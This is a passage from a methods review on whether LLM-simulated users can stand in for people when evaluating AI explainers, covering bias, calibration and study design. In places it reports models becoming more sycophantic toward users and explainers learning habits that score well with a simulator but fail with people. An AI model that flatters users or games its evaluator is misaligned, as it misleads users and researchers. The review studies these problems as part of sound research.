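In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated users in real conversations, though these were ordinary chats rather than explanations. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was the standard model, one had a description of the user in its prompt, and two had extra training on the earlier ratings, one using everyone's pooled ratings and the other adapted to each person. The conversations covered personal values, a controversial issue, emotional wellbeing and a topic of the person's choice.

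GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographics, stated values and wishes for AI behaviour. In one condition, it ranked the four models after reading the person's conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations, as a simulated explainee would.

| | Read the person's conversations | Held its own | Person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall preferences | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
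| Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Picked the person's favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

The last column shows how well people's scores for the four models matched the rankings they gave in the same session. Random guessing would pick the favourite 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o therefore predicted individual preferences poorly but came very close to the overall preferences. When it held its own conversations, it ranked all four models in the same order as people did. When it read people's conversations, it swapped the top two, which people had rated almost equally. With only four models, the correlation is easy to overrate, but the result is still encouraging.

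However, the comparison doesn't test whether a simulator favours models from its own family, because all four tested models were versions of Llama and the simulator came from OpenAI.

In the study, people and simulators both favoured longer replies, to about the same extent. With length held constant, both favoured replies that were more specific, more sycophantic (flattering or too quick to agree) and more opinionated. People gave a chatbot more credit for acting like a friend than simulators did. The shared preferences help a simulation predict human ratings, but they can also lead both groups to rate a worse explanation higher. If explainer A praises the applicant's plan to close her old card, people and simulators may both rate it above an explainer that tells her the plan won't work. Checking simulated ratings against human ratings wouldn't reveal this problem, so a researcher also needs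 to test what people learned.

Position bias was much stronger in the simulation than among people. The simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the model listed first as best 44.9 per cent of the time, and the model listed last only 7.2 per cent. For people, the four positions ranged from 23.2 to 28.6 per cent. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so this bias didn't favour any one model. If they had always listed the same model first, the bias could have decided the ranking.

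The tested models also behaved differently with simulated users. On ten-point scales, their replies were 0.41 points more sycophantic, 0.85 points more specific and 1.25 points more opinionated than with people, but they were not longer. Even a perfect judge of those conversations would therefore have been rating behaviour that real users didn't see. GPT-5.4 scored these traits and comes from the same developer as the simulator, so confirmation by a judge from another model family would strengthen the finding.

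The model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a real user did, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did. A test with simulated users could therefore fail to detect an explainer that gradually stops correcting an agreeable user.

Simulated users also avoided some subjects that people raised, such as abortion and Israel–Palestine. They often chose general debates instead, such as universal basic income or remote work. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training. In a loan study, similar training could make a simulated applicant less likely to ask whether her ethnicity had counted against her, so the study might not test how the explainer answers that question.

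### Which remedies have researchers tried?

The easiest remedy is to use simulators from other model families. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports results with Gemini models, then repeats its main tests with a simulator built on Qwen3 and with GPT-5.6 as the judge. The method that produced the most stable simulated conversations with Gemini also did so with Qwen3. Repeating tests this way can rule out an error specific to one family, but not one that all the families share.

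Another precaution is to use the same simulator for every model tested, as *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does with Claude Sonnet 5. Five experts had rated the realism of six candidate simulators in ten scenarios without knowing which was which. A fixed simulator gives every tested model the same kind of user, but that user may still suit some models better than others, and realism ratings don't measure this.

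A crossed design measures family favouritism by testing explainers from several model families with simulators from each of those families. In the invented example, the simulator from A's family put A four points ahead, although B was really six points better. If a simulator from B's family favours B just as strongly, it will put B 16 points ahead. Averaging the two results gives B's true lead, (−4 + 16) / 2 = 6, and half the gap between them gives the size of each simulator's favouritism, (16 + 4) / 2 = 10.

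Averaging cancels the favouritism only when both families favour themselves equally. If B's family showed no favouritism, B's average lead would be one point instead of six. Crossing also can't remove an error that all the simulators share. If every model gave A an extra eight points for its phrasing, A would lead by two points on average.

Awuni and colleagues carried out the full design with judge models. Shi and colleagues' tutoring results allow a rough version with simulated learners, because they pair three teachers with three students from the same model families. The Llama student gained 4.5 points more from the Llama teacher than from the Qwen teacher, and the Qwen student also gained more from the Llama teacher, by 4.0 points. If students learned better from teachers in their own family, the Llama teacher's lead should have been clearly larger with the Llama student. It was larger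 by only half a point, or one question out of 198, and the differences for the other two pairs of families were at most two questions. This small experiment gives no sign of family favouritism, but it scored exam answers against a key, so a preference about style could not affect the scoring, and no people took part.

Other attempts cover only part of the design. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two versions of a customer-service agent, each with a different simulator from the same model family (GPT-OSS 20B or 120B), and tested both versions with both simulators. Halfway through training, each version outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. These differences may be due to chance, because results varied by up to 9.5 points between rounds of testing and each version had only one training run. Zhou and colleagues also tested their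 simulated customers with a second chatbot, but didn't check whether any of them favoured a chatbot from the same model family.

Planting false explanations in a test could show whether a simulator accepts the mistakes its own model family makes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judge models with planted errors, including an answer claiming that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. Few models would make that error, so it is a poor test of shared false beliefs. A better test would use mistakes the explainer has actually made and show them to simulators from its own family, simulators from other families, and people.

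Each part of that test has some precedent. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), language models predicted another model's behaviour from explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. The explanations helped the weakest simulators and misled the strongest, so a stronger simulator isn't necessarily a safer one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a suitable test for people, which controls how often the AI is right and chooses participants who can follow an explanation but can't check the answer. Nobody appears to have given the same false explanations to both people and simulators related to the explainer.

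Of these remedies, only human calibration can detect an error shared by every simulator. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes, and Kim, Garg and colleagues advise calibrating each pairing of judge and model separately. Zerhoudi's correction shows that calibration can work for surveys, but the correction assumes that an error measured in some countries also applies to others.

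With two explainers, the researcher can't assume that the simulator's error with B also applies to A. She needs human results for A, or at least for a similar explainer from A's family. If people scored 55 with an earlier version of A and the related simulator scored 75, she could subtract that 20-point difference from the new version's simulated score of 80 and get the correct figure of 60. That correction would be too small if the new version had learned to explain in a way that suited the simulator even better.

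## When can a simulated result be trusted to hold for real users?

Whether a researcher can trust a simulated result depends on how they plan to use it. A fault that a simulated user finds in a prototype is real even if the simulation is unrealistic, but a claim that an explainer helps people understand a credit model needs evidence from people. The table ranks five uses by how much harm a misleading simulation could do.

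| Use | Cost of a misleading result | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a prototype | A few minutes spent on a false alarm | Someone can reproduce the fault |
| Piloting a study | A pointless change to a question, or a flaw that nobody notices | The researcher's judgement of each criticism, then a small human pilot |
| Choosing which explainers to test on people | A good explainer never gets tested | Correct rankings in past human studies of similar explainers |
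| Training an explainer | The explainer learns habits that work only on the simulator | Tests with other simulators, then with people |
| Claiming that an explainer helps people | People trust explanations that mislead them | Results from people who used this explainer |

Training an explainer on scores from simulated users is riskier than using those scores to choose among, say, five finished explainers. Training rewards anything that raises the simulated score, including tricks that would fail with people. The finished explainers are less likely to rely on such tricks because nobody has adapted them to the simulator.

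### Piloting a study

Simulated participants can help improve a study even if their answers are unrealistic. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in a draft study before the researcher recruits anyone. It creates 50 simulated participants with varied backgrounds, has them answer the questions, and saves the reasoning the model writes before each answer. It then looks for questions that participants understood differently.

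One survey asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past 30 days. Simulated participants who knew little about AI reasoned that they would be bad at spotting it and answered "rarely", while those who knew more answered "often". The question did not separate how much AI content people saw from how much they recognised. A simulatability test could have a similar flaw. If it asks "Should this applicant get the loan?", some people will predict the credit model's decision and others will give their own opinion.

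Hazra and colleagues compared the system's criticisms with those from human pilots and from a model that read only the study design. The simulation produced significantly more new and high-quality criticisms, at a similar or lower cost. Twelve experienced researchers also tried it on their own studies and considered it useful. It often raised problems they had otherwise found only through human pilots or interviews.

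Hazra and colleagues don't offer the system as a replacement for participants. It can show that a question has two readings, but not how many real people would choose the wrong one. A pilot study with people also reveals practical problems that a simulation would probably miss, such as people getting bored halfway through a long explanation.

### Choosing which explainers to test on people

A researcher with ten versions of an explainer might test all of them on simulated users and only the best two on people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "simulate-then-validate". They consider it less risky than replacing people altogether, because the human test can expose a bad version that did well in simulation. But the human test won't include any good versions that the researcher dropped because they did poorly in simulation.

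Statistical significance in a simulation is a poor basis for selecting changes to an explainer. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 changes to an explainer help. At those rates, the simulation would show significant effects for about eight of the 10 helpful changes and 75 of the 90 useless ones, so a change that passed would be no more likely to help than one chosen at random.

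Ranking the changes by the size of their simulated effect may work better. In another study that Hullman and colleagues cite, models correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Dou and colleagues' tutoring and writing tests also detected large differences between assistants better than small ones. Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are coarser than they look. They suggest that labs publish how they used simulations alongside the human results, so that others can measure how much coarser they are.

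*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the model. In the study, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some of them also saw a label with an AI's assessment of each headline. Three language models then simulated the same people's ratings, given the same headlines and labels, and the researchers analysed all the ratings in the same way. The first two rows below show partial η², which measures how much of the variation in ratings an effect accounts for.

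| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI's label | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Difference in that effect between political groups | 0.002 | Negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Extra points for headlines favouring one's own side over the other | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | About 0 |

The label changed the ratings of all three models, as it did with people. But the effect was 56 times as large in Llama as in people, and Llama did not reproduce people's preference for their own side. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on most measures, although this was a single experiment with fixed messages.

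The second row matters for explainers because researchers often want to know which users benefit, such as whether novices learn more than informed applicants. Gemma and Llama exaggerated the differences between groups, while GPT-5.2 almost removed them. Even if a simulation ranks explainers correctly overall, researchers who rely on it could therefore still choose the wrong one for novices.

### Training an explainer

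In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training with simulated users produces an assistant that people prefer. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, each with a different simulator and everything else the same. Two judge models scored each practice conversation, which lasted up to five turns, and the training made highly scored behaviour more likely.

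All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first had only an instruction to play a user with a particular aim. The second started with a real user's opening message and made up the rest. The third played a persona, such as an impatient user. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

They then tested the assistants in three ways. In the first, the assistants talked to simulated users, including ones they hadn't trained with, and the judges scored them from 0 to 100. The second used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, and other judge models checked each assistant's reply against a list of requirements. In the third, 283 people wrote something, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply each turn, for at least five turns.

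| Simulator used in training | Score with the role-instruction simulator | Score with the fine-tuned simulator | WildBench requirements met | People's preference over the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Role instruction | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | Not tested |
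| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-instruction simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant over the starting one (they chose it 46.5 to 54.9 per cent of the time, 95 per cent interval). They clearly preferred only the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the starting one (54.3 to 61.8 per cent). When people compared the two trained assistants, they chose the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3 per cent of the time.

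The role-instruction simulator gave the two assistants almost identical scores, so it would not have revealed this difference. The fine-tuned simulator ranked them correctly, but it also scored the assistant trained with the role instruction 12 points above the starting assistant, an improvement that people didn't notice. The judges may partly explain this discrepancy, because their scores had also guided the training.

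Using a larger model for the simulator helped only when the simulator was fine-tuned. On WildBench, the assistant beat its starting version 68.4 per cent of the time after training with a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator, and 75.0 per cent with a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter one. Larger role-playing simulators brought no significant improvement.

These results don't show that an explainer trained this way would teach people more. The human participants judged help with writing, and people can prefer an explainer without learning more from it, as Fichtel and colleagues found. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant with each simulator, so chance differences in training may explain some of the gaps between the assistants.

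They suggest testing a trained assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with as a cheap check before a human study. This would have exposed much of the weakness here. But Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's behavior. A simulator that responds realistically to today's explainer may not do so after the explainer has adapted to it over thousands of conversations.

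### Why success on past studies isn't enough

Hullman and colleagues use the term "validate-then-simulate" for checking a simulator against a few human studies and then trusting it for the next study. They think this approach can be useful for exploration but doesn't meet the standard of confirmatory research, in which a study tests a hypothesis fixed in advance.

Simulated answers can look realistic while the estimated effects are wrong, as Li and Ji (2026) argue in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. Even small errors can cause this if they favour one explainer. Hullman and colleagues cite a calculation in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

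They give two conditions for safely replacing human answers with simulated ones. The model must not have been trained on the kinds of scenario the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and its errors must not change the averages her analysis depends on. The first condition is hard to check because developers rarely publish the training data of their largest models. She can't check the second without human answers.

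*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) makes it easier to check simulators against past studies by reconstructing published experiments, running simulated participants through them, and applying the same statistical analysis to simulated and human answers. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) uses it to test ten models on 12 studies. Participants were described to each model in four ways, from no description to a full backstory, and each combination of model and description method produced 6,588 simulated participants. One score measures whether people and models agree on an effect's existence and direction, and another compares its size. The paper reports that the discrepancies varied by effect and that the way of describing participants influenced the results. A good average score across the 12 studies is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will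 match real users in a new study.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out what a researcher would have to assume to trust a simulated result. The simulated scores don't need to resemble human ones, because the researcher can use earlier human data to learn how to convert them into human scores. This conversion, called calibration, gives the right contrast under two assumptions.

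The first condition is surrogacy. Once we know an applicant's profile and simulated score, also knowing which explainer she used must not help us predict her real score. The second is comparability, which means the relationship between simulated and real scores must be the same in the new study as in the earlier data.

Calibration based on earlier explainers can easily fail for a new one. Suppose the new explainer is the first to check what people mean by "ok", a reply that simulated applicants never give. Real applicants would learn more, but the simulated scores would stay the same, so the calibration could not reveal the benefit.

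Persson and colleagues propose testing surrogacy by comparing calibrated predictions with human averages in each condition of a past study. A clear mismatch shows that the assumption is false, but a match doesn't prove that it holds for a new explainer. They also calculate how far the contrast could be off if the new simulated data covers cases that the earlier data didn't. Without further assumptions, a coverage gap of only 5 per cent with each explainer allows a worst-case error of 20 points in learning gains, which can range from −100 to 100 points.

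In tests from the website Upworthy, collected in the Upworthy Research Archive, uncorrected model outputs showed only 39 per cent of the human effect. A flexible calibration closed the gap. The simulation understated the effect here, but the studies that Hullman and colleagues cite mostly found exaggeration, so a researcher can't correct every simulated effect by shrinking it by a standard amount.

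Calibration works better if the researcher averages several simulated answers for each person. In one deliberately noisy computer experiment where the true effect was 0.30, the estimate was about 0.02 with one answer per person and 0.28 with 200. Persson and colleagues expect five to ten answers to help considerably in ordinary use.

They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new interventions that nobody has tested on people, which is where simulation would save the most.

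### How prediction-powered inference combines people and simulations

A researcher who does collect human data can still use simulations to make her estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference does this by measuring the simulator's error in a human sample and correcting for it. Hullman and colleagues recommend methods of this kind over direct substitution because they remain valid even when the simulator is biased. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is:

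corrected mean = simulated mean + average (human − simulated)

Suppose 2,000 simulated applicants gain an average of 21 points with explainer A. The researcher also tests 100 real applicants, who gain an average of 11 points, and simulations of the same 100 people, which gain an average of 19. The real applicants gain 8 points less than their simulations on average, so the corrected estimate is 21 − 8 = 13 points.

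The estimate of 13 is higher than the human average of 11 because the simulated versions of the 100 people gained two points less, on average, than the wider group of simulated applicants. This suggests that the 100 people tend to gain slightly less than applicants in general. If the simulator had scored everyone another 30 points too high, both simulated averages would have risen by 30 and the estimate would still be 13.

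How far to trust that two-point adjustment depends on how well simulated outcomes predict human ones. The researcher can therefore give it a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (simulated mean of everyone − simulated mean of the matched sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate in the example would be 12.

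The best weight is the one that makes the estimate vary least from sample to sample. Let n be the number of people, σ_h and σ_s the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes, and ρ the correlation between them. If there are so many simulated applicants that their overall mean is practically fixed, then:

variance = (σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_s + λ²σ_s²) / n

This is smallest when λ = ρσ_h/σ_s. Putting that weight back into the formula gives:

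smallest variance = σ_h²(1 − ρ²) / n

An estimate from the human sample alone has a variance of σ_h²/n, so the simulation reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. The last column below shows the effect of using a weight of 1 when human and simulated outcomes have equal variance.

| Correlation | Change in variance, best weight | 100 people are worth | Change in variance, weight of 1 |
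|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −9% | 110 people | +40% |
| 0.5 | −25% | 133 people | None |
| 0.7 | −49% | 196 people | −40% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the simulation, and even the best weight gives only a small gain. The reductions also shrink slightly when the number of simulated applicants is limited. With ten simulated applicants for every real person, the 49 per cent reduction falls to about 45 per cent.

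Gains in practice have been at the lower end. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. Another project, using two large surveys, gained up to 14 per cent. Dou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between simulated and human ratings of single tutoring sessions, which would reduce the variance by about 13 per cent.

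The method also requires the real and simulated applicants to come from the same population, or the researcher to reweight them to match. The simulator must not have been trained on the study's data, and the human sample must be large enough to measure the simulator's error reliably. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher with that many participants might be just as satisfied with the human results alone.

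### What counts as a match when every conversation differs?

In a survey, matching is simple because the person and the simulator answer the same question. In a conversation, they will say different things and receive different explanations. Prediction-powered inference allows the transcripts to differ, but it requires a simulated outcome for each real participant, produced in the same way as the outcomes for all the other simulated applicants.

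In the loan study, a matched pair would share the explainer, the credit decision and the test questions. The simulator's profile must come only from what the participant said before the conversation, such as her pretest answers and her goal, because the extra simulated applicants have no real conversation to draw on.

For the same reason, the researcher shouldn't have a model predict a participant's score from her real conversation. This might give a higher correlation, but people who never had a conversation would have none for the model to read. The errors in the two simulated averages could then differ and no longer cancel.

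The extra profiles could come from a short pretest questionnaire. For example, 1,000 people might answer it, and a random 250 of them might use an explainer. The simulator could then play each of the 1,000 people several times.

### A protocol for comparing two explainers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether explainer A or B better helps people predict a credit model's decisions. The plan below uses simulation where it costs little and makes the final comparison with real users.

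1. She chooses a main outcome, such as the percentage of 20 new decisions that people predict correctly without the explainer's help. She adds a separate measure of over-reliance if people will act on the system's advice. She also decides what difference would matter, say five percentage points. Zerhoudi recommends fixing this margin without looking at how precise the human data is. Otherwise, a small, imprecise study would make the simulator look better.

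2. She lists the models, prompts and settings she might use before running any of them. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) advises this because researchers have so many choices. If she has earlier human data, she picks the settings using one part and checks them on another. The paper tried this on two studies and found that it worked less well in the one with the smaller sample, probably because the data was noisier.

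3. She runs the controls. These include a conversation with an explainer that knows nothing about the credit model, a false explanation, and simulators from several model families. If simulated applicants do as well with the uninformed explainer as with A and B, she makes the test harder or stops using the simulation to compare them.

4. She simulates A and B with the same profiles, running each profile several times. She fixes any faults this reveals and repeats the simulation with the final versions. She then records the predicted contrast, with a date, before collecting human results.

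5. She randomly assigns people to A or B. If their scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, she needs about 123 people per explainer to estimate the contrast to within five points either way. With prediction-powered inference and many simulated applicants, a correlation of 0.36 would reduce this to about 107, and a correlation of 0.7 to 63. Unless a pilot has shown what the correlation is, she should plan for 123.

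6. She reports the human contrast first and the corrected one second, using an analysis she specified in advance. She then judges the simulator by the 95 per cent interval for its error, the simulated contrast minus the human one. If the whole interval lies within five points of zero, the data supports the simulator. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the data contradicts it. Anything else leaves the question unresolved.

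Checking a simulator rarely saves money on a single comparison. Even if the simulated and human contrasts were identical, the researcher would need about 123 people per explainer to show that the error was less than five points. If the contrasts differed by two points, she would need about 340. The smaller sample would already be enough to estimate the contrast from people alone. The check is worthwhile only if she can reuse the simulator for later comparisons, and then she is relying on comparability again.

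*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a similar requirement. Researchers would calibrate simulated estimates on paired human data and use them only if they passed an equivalence test with a margin set in advance. Safety-critical claims would still need independent validation with people. Claims about an explainer that might lead someone to rely on wrong medical or financial advice should probably count as safety-critical.

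The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the simulation. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) calls for model versions and settings, prompts, interaction logs, results from an open model, validation against human judgement, and a statement of limitations. For this study, the researcher should also publish the profiles, the results of each simulator and control, and any settings she tried and rejected.

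Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 software-engineering papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five shared enough to rerun their studies, and none of the reruns fully reproduced the original results.
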